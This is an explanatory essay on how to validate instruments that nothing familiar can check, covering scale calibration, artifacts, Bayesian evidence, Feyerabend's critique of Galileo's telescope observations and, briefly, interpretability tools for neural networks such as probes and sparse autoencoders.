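# How to validate an instrument where nothing familiar can check it: Galileo's telescope and its modern counterparts

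## What a reading is, and how instruments are normally checked

A scientific instrument turns some property of an object into a reading that a person can use, such as a number on a display, an image or a written description. People normally trust an instrument because its readings agree with things they already know. A thermometer shows about 100 °C in boiling water at sea level, so they believe it when it shows 38 °C under a child's tongue. Trust is harder to justify when the instrument is the only means anyone has of examining the object. This was true of Galileo's telescope when he turned it on the planets, and it is true of the programs that researchers now use to look inside artificial neural networks. A real feature of the object and a by-product of the instrument can then look exactly alike. Scientists have several ways of trying to tell them apart, all of them substitutes for the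 ordinary check against something known, which anyone can do with a kitchen scale and an object of known weight.

### Checking a kitchen scale

A U.S. nickel weighs 5.00 grams, according to the U.S. Mint's *Coin Specifications*, so weighing one is a cheap way to test a scale. Cook's Illustrated's *Ensuring Weight and Temperature Accuracy* (2015) recommends this check. If the scale is off and can't be adjusted, the article advises writing the discrepancy on masking tape, sticking it to the scale and allowing for it when weighing.

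The nickel is a reference object, something whose true state people know independently of the instrument under test. Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with reference objects and correcting or bounding its errors. The official definition, from the JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, has two steps. The first establishes how the known values of the standards relate to what the instrument shows, with the uncertainties on both sides. The second uses that relation to convert later indications into results. Weighing the coin is the first step, and the masking tape is the second.

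Weighing one coin can show that a scale is wrong, but not what kind of error it has. If the scale shows 6 grams for a 5-gram nickel, it might be adding a gram to everything or exaggerating everything by 20%. Ten nickels, which weigh 50 grams, would show up as 51 in the first case and 60 in the second. A lump of dough that shows 306 grams would really weigh 305 grams if the error is constant, but only 255 if it is proportional. Weighing the same nickel twenty times would not reveal which error the scale has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that results are precise when they lie close to each other and accurate when they lie close to the true value, so a scale that showed 6 grams all twenty times would be precise but inaccurate.

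Shop scales need a more accurate check than coins can provide. NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?*, from the US national measurement laboratory, describes how inspectors load a scale up to its full capacity, usually 30 pounds, with weights of 1, 2 and 5 pounds, and test light loads with smaller weights. The inspectors' weights need checking too, because moisture and wear alter them. State or local laboratories compare them with a better-kept set, calibrate that set against reference weights supplied by NIST, and periodically send the reference weights back to NIST for comparison with the official kilogram. Each comparison adds a little uncertainty, but the total is negligible for weighing groceries.

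Even this check relies on a small inference, from the metal the inspector tests the scale with to the tomatoes the customer buys. Nobody worries about this, because everyone understands how a scale works and has no reason to think it weighs three pounds of tomatoes differently from three pounds of steel. That reassurance is much harder to get for less familiar instruments and objects.

### What goes into a reading

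The "306" on the display describes the scale, while "the dough weighs 305 grams, give or take a gram" is a claim about the dough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this distinction and stresses that inferring the second from the first requires assumptions about the object, the instrument, the surroundings and the calibration itself. *Calibration* (Soler, Wieber and colleagues, 2013) says more bluntly that an apparatus's outputs are just marks without a definite physical meaning until someone has correctly calibrated it.

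The assumptions are necessary because a reading depends on the instrument as well as the object. Bright stars in many telescope images have long spikes, and ViewSpace's *Did You Know* explains that these come from the observation, not the stars. NASA (2022) traces the spikes in images from the Webb space telescope to the shape of the main mirror and the struts that hold the smaller one. Light that hits a strut spreads into a line at right angles to it. Surroundings can also change a reading by changing the instrument, as when a measuring rod lengthens on a warm day.

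Analysis is everything that happens between the raw signal and the finished result, and in modern instruments it can be most of the work. The observer can also introduce error. John Norton's *Experience Generalized* (2025), a philosopher's account of how instruments have taken over from the senses, reproduces a printed pattern that seems to roll in waves as the eye moves across it. Soler and colleagues note that some philosophers count even trained scientists among the things that need calibrating, since two of them may read the same instrument differently.

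An artifact is a feature of a reading that comes from the instrument, the analysis or the observer rather than the object. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes the definition that the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen worked out after finding that philosophers of science had no standard one. Under their definition, something must disrupt the normal causal chain from the object to the data, but whether the result is an artifact also depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on an ultrasound screen. An anatomist should discard the sparkles because there are none in the kidney itself, but a doctor looking for stones can use them because they show that something is scattering the sound in a distinctive way. So nobody can say whether a feature is an artifact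 without specifying the claim that the reading is supposed to support.

A reference object lets people separate what the object contributes to a reading from what the instrument contributes. An amateur experiment did this in March 2023, when owners of Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra phone were getting suspiciously good pictures of the Moon. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) reports that a Reddit user blurred a picture of the Moon until the detail was gone, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with the phone. The phone's picture contained detail that was not on the screen. The user knew exactly what was on the screen, and a lens cannot add that kind of detail, so it had to come from the phone's image processing.

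Samsung denied that the phone lays a stored photograph over the user's own. Samsung (2023) describes software that recognises the Moon, merges more than ten frames and then uses deep learning to enhance the detail. The denial is consistent with the experiment, which shows that the processing supplied the detail but not how it did so.

The obvious check, comparing the phone's pictures of the real Moon with a lunar atlas, would probably have missed this. A phone that turns a smudge into the familiar face of the Moon gets the craters roughly right, so its pictures would agree quite well with the atlas. The blurred image worked as a reference object because it differed from the object the software was designed for.

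### Four ways of having nothing to check against

Some objects are too far away for anyone to visit and compare with the instrument's reading. The first picture of a black hole, which astronomers published in 2019, came from radio telescopes spread across the Earth. *Experience Generalized* recounts that several teams processed the data in parallel over two years, and that the image is their consensus. Astronomers can partly make up for the lack of a direct check by calibrating on celestial objects whose properties they already know well, called calibration sources, before moving to unknown ones. This helps to the extent that the unknown object resembles the known ones, and it assumes that the known properties are correct.

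An object on the laboratory bench can also be too small to check by eye. In ptychography, a microscope records many slightly shifted images of a specimen. Each image looks like a blur, but a computer works out a clear picture from the whole set. Nobody can check that picture by holding the specimen closer to the eye.

The first thermometers were hard to check because nobody had ever measured temperature. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, an investigator needs to know the temperature at each point, which requires a thermometer that is already reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theory could not solve this problem, because no one can apply a theory of temperature to particular objects before choosing a way to measure it.

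Neural networks are a stranger case because they are open to inspection but still hard to check. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) calls them closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Anyone who has a network's files can record every number it computes, change one and run it again. Astronomers have no such access to the objects they observe. But *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) observes that researchers rarely have a ground truth (a known right answer) against which to judge an explanation of a network, and that they still dispute whether such a thing exists. A closer look at a distant object would help astronomers check what a telescope shows, but more access to a network does not supply the missing ground truth.

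### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of stages, called layers. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. When a model processes the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a middle layer might produce several thousand numbers for the final word. The model then produces "Paris", so those numbers presumably have something to do with Paris, but none is labeled. An interpretability tool is any method that reports what the network represents or computes at such a point.

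A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a chosen property from a model's activations. To build one for past tense, for example, a researcher might run 2,000 sentences of known tense through the model, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum of them that is high for past tense and low for present. If the probe then classifies 95% of new sentences correctly, information about tense can be recovered from the activations. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information, because the researcher knows the tense of each sentence but has no known answers about the network to check against.

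A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns its own set of features, often tens of thousands, without anyone choosing a property in advance. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few of these features, and its training favours combinations that use few features while closely reproducing the original list. A researcher then collects the texts on which a given feature is strongest and, if nearly all of them are about bridges, labels the feature "bridges". All the contributions described above are present here. The feature may reflect something in the model, but it may also reflect the training's bias towards few features or the selection of texts, and the label is one person's summary of those texts.

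### How far a reading should change someone's mind

Probability theory gives an exact rule for how much a reading is worth as evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Prior odds are the odds before the reading, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this reading if the feature is real, divided by the probability of getting it if the feature is not real.

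Suppose about one star in ten of a given type has a faint companion, so the prior odds that such a star has one are 1 to 9. A survey instrument reports 80% of the companions that exist (its detection rate) and also reports one beside 10% of the stars that have none (its false-positive rate). The likelihood ratio for a reported companion is 80 divided by 10, or 8. When the instrument reports a companion, the posterior odds are therefore 8 to 9, and the probability that the star has one rises from 10% to about 47%.

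Many people find this figure surprisingly low for an instrument that sounds fairly good, and counting makes it easier to accept. Of 1,000 such stars, 100 have companions, and the instrument reports 80 of them. It also reports companions beside 90 of the 900 stars that have none. So 80 of its 170 reports are right, or about 47%. A reading of no companion leaves less doubt, since only 20 of the 830 stars with that reading have one, about 2.4%. That is mostly because companions were rare to begin with. A reading of no companion is actually the weaker evidence, because it divides the odds of a companion by 4.5, while a report of one multiplies them by 8.

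Most of the leverage is in the false-positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 80% to a perfect 100% would lift the 47% only to 53%. Here is what happens if the detection rate stays at 80% and the false-positive rate varies:

| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 90% |
| 10% | 8 | 47% |
| 40% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the instrument reports a companion as often when there is none as when there is one, so its reports are no evidence that a companion exists, however sharp the images look.

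The difficulty is where the two rates come from. To measure a detection rate directly, someone has to run the instrument on objects that are known to have the feature and count the reports. A false-positive rate takes objects that are known to lack it. Both are reference objects, so where there are none, nobody can measure either rate directly, and someone who quotes "80%" and "10%" is relying on an argument of some other kind. (The prior odds are often a guess as well, for an object that no one has examined before.)

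Investigators can learn about the rates indirectly. Testing the instrument on familiar objects gives both rates, but only for familiar objects. Running it on a blank target helps them estimate the false-positive rate, and running it on a target built to contain the feature helps them estimate the detection rate, provided that both targets resemble the real case closely enough. A second instrument can help if its errors have different causes, because the two would then seldom show the same false feature.

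## Why Galileo's telescope could not be checked in the sky: Feyerabend's account

Galileo Galilei was teaching mathematics at Padua in 1609 when he heard that a Dutchman had built a device that made distant things look near. He built his own, a tube with a lens at each end, and within about four months he had improved his telescopes from three times magnification to twenty. In March 1610 he announced in a short book, *The Sidereal Messenger*, that the Moon had mountains and that four previously unknown bodies circled Jupiter.

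Nobody could go there and look. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Against Method* (1993), used this episode to argue that Galileo had no adequate reason to trust what the telescope showed him in the sky, that he trusted it anyway, and that science was better off for it. The argument fills chapters 8 to 10 of the book's third edition and goes roughly like this:

1. Galileo did not know enough optics to show from theory that his telescope gave true pictures.
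2. He trusted it because trial and error had made it work on Earth, where anyone could compare the picture with the object.
3. Success on Earth did not carry over to the sky. People believed that the heavens consisted of different matter, and the eye lacks its usual aids there.
4. The first observations of the sky were confused, sometimes contradictory, and in places wrong in ways that the naked eye could detect.
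5. The one theory that might have separated true appearances from false ones, Johannes Kepler's account of where an image appears, failed easy tests.
6. Some telescopic readings did agree with Nicolaus Copernicus's theory that the Earth and the planets circle the Sun. Galileo used the agreement to support both the theory and the telescope, although each was doubtful on its own.
7. Since evidence could not bring people round, persuasion had to.

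Nearly all of Feyerabend's argument is about whether anyone in 1610 had good grounds for trusting the telescope, and only the final item is about what actually changed people's minds. One can accept his view of the grounds and reject his view of the history, and the historical record gives some reason to do that.

### Windows at sixteen miles

Galileo wrote that he had worked out the telescope through deep study of the theory of refraction, the bending of light as it passes between air and glass. Feyerabend did not believe him, and the evidence supports Feyerabend. More than half a year after publishing his discoveries, Galileo was still asking for a copy of Kepler's 1604 book on optics. When a visitor asked him in 1614 how to build a telescope of a chosen power, he called the matter difficult and complained that Kepler's second book on optics was so obscure that perhaps Kepler himself had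 not understood it. His writings contain no calculations for the instrument. Galileo also promised his readers a full theory of the telescope, but the historian Mario Biagioli notes in *Replication or Monopoly?* that he never published one and that no manuscript survives.

Feyerabend thought that even a better theory of optics would not have been enough to validate the telescope. What a person sees through a telescope also depends on how the eye and brain respond to unusual light, and a theory of refraction covers only what happens to light in the glass.

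On Earth none of this mattered much, because people could check what the telescope showed. On 16 April 1611 Galileo showed the telescope to a group on the Janiculum, a hill in Rome. Julius Caesar Lagalla, a philosophy professor who was there, wrote that they counted every window of a duke's palace sixteen Italian miles away (about 27 km). They also read an inscription at the Lateran, at least two miles off, clearly enough to see the periods between the letters. Anyone who doubted the window count could ride out to the palace and count again, so the palace served as a reference object.

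Galileo also had a way to check magnification. *The Sidereal Messenger* tells readers to fix two squares of paper to a wall, one with 400 times the area of the other, then view the small one through the telescope with one eye and the large one directly with the other. If they appear equal, the telescope magnifies twenty times in width. The check replaces a vague impression of size with a comparison, and it needs only a wall that the observer can walk up to.

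Observations of the sky were harder to agree on, even for the guests in Rome. According to a newsletter of the time, some had come expressly to see Jupiter's moons and two "companions" of Saturn (its rings, which early telescopes could not show properly). They stayed until one in the morning and still did not agree about what they had seen.

Feyerabend gives two reasons why the daytime success should not have reassured them. The first is that, in the Aristotelian physics of the period, celestial bodies consisted of special matter that obeyed its own laws, so nobody could assume that a lens would treat light from the stars as it treated light from a palace. This reason was already losing its force by 1610. Schuster (2020), in *Galileo and the Telescope*, points out that the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had observed a new star in 1572 and a comet in 1577 that passed through regions where the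 heavens were supposed to be solid and unchanging. Astronomers who accepted those results had less reason to think that the sky was a separate realm.

The second reason is about perception and does not depend on outdated physics. Someone who sees coloured fringes round the edges of a palace through a bad lens can discount them because they remember what palaces look like from close by. Feyerabend compares this to reading. People can pick out sloppy letters of a familiar alphabet from a tangle of stray lines, but with an unfamiliar alphabet they cannot tell which lines belong to the letters. Nobody had seen Jupiter from close by, so observers could not use memory to discount the telescope's distortions. The sky also lacks the cues that help people judge size and distance on the ground, such as one thing overlapping another or a tree of known height.

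The effect can be large. The optical physicist Vasco Ronchi, whose work Feyerabend drew on heavily, reported that some observers see a telescope's image as inside the tube, and that others place it where they notice no magnification. In 1937 Feyerabend himself built a reflecting telescope that should have magnified about 150 times, and was disappointed that the Moon looked only about five times larger and seemed to hang just beyond the eyepiece.

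So the sky differed from the palace in ways that could affect what people saw, but this doesn't prove that the difference spoiled any particular observation. The philosopher Philip Kitcher later argued that a boundary of this kind matters only if crossing it changes how well the method works. As evidence of errors, Feyerabend pointed to the observations themselves, which he thought showed that much had gone wrong.

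### Two nights in Bologna

Feyerabend's best-known example is Galileo's visit to Bologna on 24 and 25 April 1610. Giovanni Magini, the professor of mathematics there, who was hostile to Galileo's claims, had more than twenty learned men at his house to try the telescope. Martin Horky, a young Bohemian who worked for Magini, wrote to Kepler that he had tested it day and night. He said it worked wonderfully on earthly objects but was deceptive in the heavens, because some fixed stars appeared double. According to Horky, everyone present admitted this, and Galileo slipped away early on the 26th, silent and sad. Magini told Kepler that nobody had seen the new planets distinctly.

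Reports like these worried Kepler, who had endorsed the discoveries in print without having seen them. In August he begged Galileo for witnesses. Galileo named himself, the Grand Duke of Tuscany and the duke's ambassador as witnesses, and mentioned many others in several cities who preferred to keep quiet. Feyerabend reasonably found this answer unimpressive.

But Horky gave a different account in a pamphlet attacking Galileo a few weeks later. According to Biagioli, Horky wrote that he had seen two tiny spots near Jupiter on the 24th and all four on the 25th. Galileo's private observing log has the same configurations for those nights. Horky had asked Galileo why the other two were missing on the 24th, when the sky was clear, so he was expecting four spots and still saw two. He is therefore unlikely to have seen only what he was told to see, and he was not trying to help Galileo.

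The quarrel at Bologna was therefore largely about what the spots were. Horky thought the telescope produced them. Biagioli accepts that stars probably did appear double in the instrument, and notes that early telescopes also gave coloured fringes and blurred images towards the edge of the view. Someone who had looked through such a telescope for two evenings could reasonably wonder whether four extra spots were real. Galileo was confident because he had followed the spots over many nights as they changed position. He spent two nights in Bologna on his way home from three weeks in Tuscany, and left because his teaching in Padua was about to resume. Horky seems to have embellished the story by saying that he left sad.

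The doubled stars were hard to interpret because some stars really are double. When the telescope showed two points of light where the eye saw one, the second could be an artifact or a discovery. Graney and Sipes (2008) mention that in 1617 Galileo made very precise records of Mizar, a star in the Great Bear that a telescope splits into two, and they cite work that found his telescopes optically good. This evidence counts against the idea that Galileo was working with a hopeless instrument, though precise work in 1617 does not prove that the telescope of April 1610 was equally good.

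### The Moon in pictures and in words

Feyerabend also thought that Galileo's reports about the Moon contradicted each other. Galileo described the terminator, the line between the Moon's lit and dark parts, as jagged, and took this as proof of mountains and valleys. Yet he described the Moon's outer edge as perfectly smooth. If mountains cover the Moon, its edge should look jagged too.

Galileo saw the difficulty and offered two explanations. One was that many mountain ranges stand behind each other near the edge, so that the peaks of one fill the gaps in another. The other was that a layer of vapour round the Moon hides the true edge. The second explanation is wrong because the Moon has practically no atmosphere, and Feyerabend found the first implausible given where the mountains are. He added that Kepler, using only his eyes, had already reported that the edge looked imperfect.

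There is a simpler answer in Galileo's own measurements. He had seen peaks shining inside the dark part of the Moon, as far from the terminator as one-twentieth of the Moon's diameter. Taking the Moon's radius as 1,000 miles, that distance is 100 miles. Sunlight that grazes the surface at the terminator travels in a straight line, so a peak that catches it 100 miles further on must stand at a distance from the Moon's centre of

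√(1,000² + 100²) ≈ 1,005 miles.

The peak is therefore almost five miles high (Galileo cautiously wrote more than four). At the terminator, a peak that high showed up as a bright point 100 miles beyond the boundary. At the Moon's outer edge, the same mountain would stick out by only its own five miles, which is half a percent of the Moon's radius and less than five seconds of arc. Magnified twenty times, that is about a minute and a half of arc, close to the finest detail a good eye can make out. Through Galileo's imperfect lenses, a mountainous Moon should have looked rough across its face but smooth at its edge, so the two observations don't conflict, though Galileo did not make this argument himself.

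The charge about the drawings has held up less well. Feyerabend quoted an astronomer's verdict that nobody could safely match any feature in Galileo's pictures with a known feature of the Moon. Linda Hall Library's *The Face of the Moon*, an exhibition of rare books and maps, calls several features in one of the 1610 engravings quite recognisable, including the mountains east of the dark plain called Mare Imbrium, and identifies the large crater near the middle as probably Albategnius. Righini, in *Telescope in the making the Galileo first telescopic observations*, measured the positions of some distinctive structures in the engravings and concluded that Galileo took great care to be faithful. Galileo also painted the Moon in watercolour. To work out when he made each painting, *A chronology of some lunar drawings by Galileo Galilei* compares its terminator with simulations of the Moon at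 particular hours, which would be pointless if the pictures did not resemble the Moon.

Specialists still disagree about how accurate the images are. Tucci (2023), in *Was Galileo accurate in recording Moon's images in Sydereus Nuncius?*, reports that the astronomer Guglielmo Righini believed he could detect in them the Moon's slight rocking as seen from Earth, and that the historian Owen Gingerich replied that they were too rough for such a measurement. This dispute is about fine detail and is much narrower than the claim that nothing in the images can be identified.

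In 1980 one of these specialists, Ewan Whitaker, complained in the journal *Science* that Feyerabend had misrepresented Galileo's skill. Feyerabend answered that he had never endorsed the low opinion he quoted. He also granted that Galileo's copperplates were much better than the woodcuts in the book, but said he had based his account on the published version. He seems to have been mistaken about that version, since according to Linda Hall Library the original Venice edition had the engravings. The crude, wrongly oriented woodcuts come from a pirated edition that a Frankfurt press rushed out in the same year as the original.

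Feyerabend's complaint that Galileo drew the big round crater far too large does hold up. He calculated that a crater of the drawn size would be more than 3½ minutes of arc across, easily large enough to see without a telescope, yet nobody sees one. LPOD's *What Did Galileo See?* (2014) agrees that if the crater is Albategnius, Galileo drew it almost three times too large and well out of position. A third of 3½ minutes is a little over one minute, about the limit of naked-eye vision, which explains why the real crater does not stand out. So the size was an artifact, and a contemporary could have caught it by looking at the Moon with the naked eye. But the crater is probably real, and the likeliest source of the error is Galileo's drawing, perhaps because the crater had impressed him. Feyerabend treated the drawing as evidence that the observation was an illusion, but the wrong size is not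 enough to show that.

Galileo's main evidence for mountains was the changing pattern described in the text of *The Sidereal Messenger*, not the drawings. The small dark spots always had their dark side towards the Sun and a bright rim on the side away from it. Bright points appeared inside the dark part, grew, and joined the lit region within an hour or two, just as sunrise lights mountaintops on Earth before it reaches the plains. A scratch or bubble in a lens would not produce spots that darken and shrink according to the position of the Sun.

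Feyerabend replied to an argument of this type, made by the philosopher Ernan McMullin about Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus. He said that regular behaviour that everyone can see does not prove that something is real, because rainbows and haloes are regular too, and medieval writers on optics knew of regular illusions produced by lenses and mirrors. This reply works against anyone who infers a solid object from a regular pattern, but it is weaker against the more modest conclusion that the telescope did not create the pattern. Although a rainbow is not a solid arch, it isn't a defect of the eye. Biagioli makes a similar distinction. A reader could accept that the telescope did not produce the changing lights on the Moon and still refuse to call them mountains. To argue that they were mountains, Galileo had to rely on the comparison with sunrise on Earth.

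### Where an image seems to be

Kepler's theory of vision is Feyerabend's most technical example. It gave a rule for where a person sees an image after a lens or mirror has bent the light. The rays are extended backwards in straight lines from the direction in which they enter the eye, and the image appears at the point where they meet. The mind supposedly does something similar to place the image there.

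A magnifying glass is enough to test this. Put an object at distance *u* from a lens of focal length *f*, with *u* a little less than *f*. The backward lines then meet on the object's side of the lens, at a distance of

*uf* / (*f* − *u*).

For a lens with a focal length of 10 cm and an object 9.8 cm away, this puts the image 490 cm away, or nearly 5 metres. Moving the object back one millimetre, to 9.9 cm, puts the image nearly 10 metres away. At 10 cm the lines become parallel and the image should be infinitely far off. But anyone who looks at print through such a lens sees it somewhat enlarged and roughly where the page is, however carefully they adjust the lens. Feyerabend concluded that plain facts refuted the only theory that could have sorted out what people saw through the telescope.

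He was right that the rule fails as an account of what people experience, but it is sound as geometry, and opticians still use it to calculate image positions. Most of Galileo's evidence did not depend on the part that fails. The number of dots beside Jupiter, and the side on which each one lies, depend on the directions from which the light arrives, not on whether the planet seems to float inside the tube or to lie at an immense distance. A theory of apparent distance would help to explain why observers, including Feyerabend with his reflector, disagreed about how much bigger things looked, but Galileo could avoid this problem by using two squares of paper.

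### Two unknowns

Feyerabend thought that Galileo resolved all these difficulties by relying on Copernicus. The relevant observations are of Venus and Mars, and Schuster works through the arithmetic. In Copernicus's system, Venus is about six times farther from the Earth at its most distant than at its closest, so the area of its disc should vary by a factor of about 36. Mars's distance varies by a factor of about eight, so the area of its disc should vary by a factor of about 60. To the naked eye, Mars appears to change by a factor of about four, and Venus hardly at all. Through the telescope, Galileo reported factors of about 60 for Mars and 40 for Venus.

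The match is impressive, but using it as evidence for Copernicus assumes that the telescope is reliable, and using it as evidence for the telescope assumes that Copernicus is right. Feyerabend quotes Franz Hammer, an editor of Kepler's works, who said that Galileo's book contains two unknowns, each solved with the help of the other. Feyerabend thought this was too kind, because he believed both ideas were known to be false. In his view, naked-eye observation refuted Copernicus, and the Moon and the doubled stars refuted the idea that the telescope was reliable.

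Feyerabend presents this evidence as changes in the planets' *brightness*, but the passages he quotes from Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632 are about how *large* the planets look. (In chapter 10 he also attaches the figures to the wrong planets, giving 40 for Mars and 60 for Venus.) The distinction matters, especially for Venus. As the University of Oxford's *The phases of Venus, 1610-23* explains, Venus looks far larger as a crescent than when it is full. It is nearest to the Earth when most of its lit side faces away. If Venus comes close enough for its disc to cover nearly 30 times the area it does at its most distant, but only a tenth of the disc is lit, its total light increases by a factor of about three. Taking the phases into account, Copernicus's theory therefore predicts that Venus will change enormously in apparent size but only modestly in brightness.

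In a footnote, Feyerabend gives the actual variation in brightness as one magnitude for Venus and four for Mars. Each magnitude is a factor of about 2.5, so Venus varies by about that much and Mars by a factor of about 40. Neither figure counts against Copernicus. In another footnote, Feyerabend notes that writers in antiquity already regarded the changes in both planets as obvious to the eye. So if the evidence had been about brightness, naked-eye observation would not have refuted Copernicus.

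The conflict was over apparent size, which is hard to measure with the naked eye. Even at its largest, Venus is only about a minute of arc across, so people mostly see glare. Galileo attributed the glare to the eye and tried to show that it could be reduced without a telescope. Feyerabend called this explanation largely ad hoc, meaning that Galileo adopted it to get rid of the problem. Still, the explanation weakens the claim that observation had refuted Copernicus, since that claim relied on the naked eye, which could not make the measurement.

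The argument remains circular if "brightness" is replaced with "size", because size is what the telescope and Copernicus agreed about. A more serious complication is that the telescope's observations fit Tycho Brahe's system equally well. In that system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Schuster stresses that its geometry is equivalent to that of Copernicus, so it predicts the same phases and the same changes in size. The second unknown was therefore only how the distances of the planets change, which an astronomer could accept without believing that the Earth moves.

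Solving two unknowns together isn't obviously a mistake, either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious astronomer gives a 20% chance to the telescope showing the relative sizes of discs correctly and, independently, a 20% chance to the planets' distances varying as Copernicus and Tycho say. The chance that both are true is 4%. If both are true, let the chance of observing changes close to 40 and 60 be 90%. If either is false, let the chance of getting those figures by accident be 5%. Observing them then raises the probability of each idea from 20% to about 52%, so two doubtful ideas can legitimately support each other.

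But if the chance of an accidental match is 50% instead of 5%, the same observation raises confidence in the telescope only from 20% to about 22%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how surprising the match would be if one of the ideas were wrong. Galileo's defenders can say that it would be very surprising, because the theory had fixed both numbers long before anyone had a telescope. But Galileo knew what numbers he was hoping for, and Schuster emphasises that he picked out the phenomena that suited him and explained away the rest, such as the telescope's failure to enlarge stars as it enlarged planets. A few matches are weaker evidence when they are chosen from many readings. Feyerabend was right that the harmony fell short of independent confirmation of the telescope, but wrong to treat it as having no evidential value.

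### Nine months

People accepted the evidence quickly, which is odd if it was as poor as Feyerabend says. Biagioli dates the end of serious debate over the discoveries to 17 December 1610, when the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome confirmed them, about nine months after Galileo published them. For about two of those months, Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe. Observers also had to obtain a new kind of instrument or learn to make one.

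Historians have interpreted this speed differently. Biagioli describes Stillman Drake, a leading Galileo scholar, as treating the telescopic evidence as unproblematic and the objections as silly. Drake conceded only that good astronomers had trouble finding a suitable telescope. Albert Van Helden, a historian of the telescope, took the practical and perceptual obstacles much more seriously and regarded the observations as a considerable achievement. But he too found the time Galileo needed to convince reasonable people "astonishingly short". Feyerabend was just as surprised, and concluded that the Jesuits and others had either ignored the standards of their own philosophy or applied them laxly.

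Biagioli's own explanation starts from how little Galileo helped other astronomers. Galileo sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who could do him favours and were unlikely to compete with him. He did not send one to Kepler, who had publicly supported him and pleaded for an instrument, and he gave the Roman Jesuits advice about a sturdy mount instead of a telescope. His book left out the size of the lenses and how he had ground them. This behaviour makes sense if he thought that others would easily see what he had seen and then beat him to the next discovery, but it would be strange if he feared that nobody could see it. Others could indeed manage it, since a Venetian merchant with no background in astronomy saw Jupiter's moons within two months using a telescope he had made himself.

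The secrecy partly supports Feyerabend's account, because it meant that many people who wanted to examine the instrument in 1610 could not. But he also argues that sympathy for Copernicus led people to accept the telescope despite gaps in the evidence. The Jesuits who confirmed the discoveries were not Copernicans, and Biagioli finds that arguments about what the discoveries meant for the rival systems became common only after people had accepted the discoveries. He finds no sign that belief in either system determined what observers saw, and Horky's two spots are a good example.

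The case that Galileo relied on persuasion is much stronger for his later, longer campaign for the moving Earth than for his campaign for the telescope. In the *Dialogue*, he wrote as if the only choice were between Copernicus and the ancients, ignoring Tycho, whose system the telescope supported equally well. Schuster considers this an undeserved rhetorical success. Feyerabend tends to treat the two campaigns as one, so Galileo's salesmanship for Copernicus in 1632 seems to show how the telescope won acceptance in 1610.

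Feyerabend also retreated a little on what he meant by persuasion. The philosopher Alan Chalmers had objected that propaganda may have played a part in Galileo's efforts to change the social conditions of science, but not in his contributions to science itself, which Chalmers located mainly in a later book on mechanics. Feyerabend answered that the later book does not deal with the change to Copernicus's theory, where the deep concepts were at stake. He added that he was prepared to call Galileo's methods rational, and that they were "trickery" only by the standards of philosophies with too narrow an idea of reason. That position is reasonable, but much less startling than the claim that Copernicus's theory survived because people overruled reason.

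### What the argument needs

Feyerabend is right about several facts. Galileo could not justify the telescope from optical theory, and people had learned only by trial and error that it worked on the ground. Observers looking at the sky could not rely on memory or familiar cues, the early telescopes did produce spurious images, and Kepler's rule does not correctly describe what people see. But Feyerabend's claims that the lunar drawings are unrecognisable and that the Moon's smooth edge contradicts its mountains do not hold up, and neither does his use of planetary brightness. The failure at Bologna was real, but the disagreement was about spots that even a hostile witness had seen.

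These losses matter little to Feyerabend's argument about justification, which requires only that in 1610 there was no adequate theory of the telescope, no other way to examine Jupiter, and no guarantee that an instrument that worked on palaces would also work on planets. All of that would have been true even if Galileo had drawn every crater perfectly. Feyerabend used the mistakes and contradictions to suggest that the telescope's false-positive rate in the sky was high. Judging by the evidence historians have since assembled, the rate was probably lower than he thought, at least in Galileo's hands, but the professors at Magini's house could not have known that.

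The argument about persuasion depends far more on the history and holds up less well. Mario Günther (2013), in *A Defence of Falsificationism against Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism*, argues that propaganda was unnecessary. The two sides largely agreed about what one sees with and without the telescope, but disagreed about which to rely on. Once somebody openly states "the telescope is reliable" as a hypothesis, people can criticise and test it like any other. He's right that stating the assumption is better than taking it for granted, but testing it would still require something in the sky, or something enough like it, for which the correct reading was already known.

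## First test: check the instrument on familiar objects, then justify the extension

The obvious first test of an instrument is to try it on objects for which the correct reading is known, then argue that the unfamiliar object is no different in any way that matters. In 1610 there were plenty of known objects, but nearly all of them were on the ground. Feyerabend thought Galileo had no adequate argument for extending the telescope's use from these to the sky. Kitcher thought Galileo had a good one, and in a 2001 essay, *Real Realism*, he generalised it into what he called the Galilean strategy.

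### Three premises

Kitcher starts from the demonstrations on the ground. After the telescope had shown distant buildings correctly in Venice, nobody worried that it might fail on buildings in London, because nothing about London could affect how the lenses worked. Galileo had to make the difference between the Earth and the sky seem just as irrelevant. Kitcher thinks he did so partly by using details at the limit of ordinary eyesight. People with sharp eyes can make out some details that others can see only through the telescope, so they could check what it showed. This check also worked in the sky, for example on the Pleiades, a cluster in which people with good eyes count more stars than others do. Galileo also listed changes in the supposedly unchanging heavens, which made the boundary between the Earth and the sky look doubtful.

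Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, turned this into an argument with numbered premises about any method M:

- **GS1:** M gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary between what people can check without M and what they can't.
- **GS2:** The prevailing reasons for thinking that this boundary affects M's reliability are mistaken.
- **GS3:** There is a significant positive reason to expect M's success on checkable matters to carry over to uncheckable ones.

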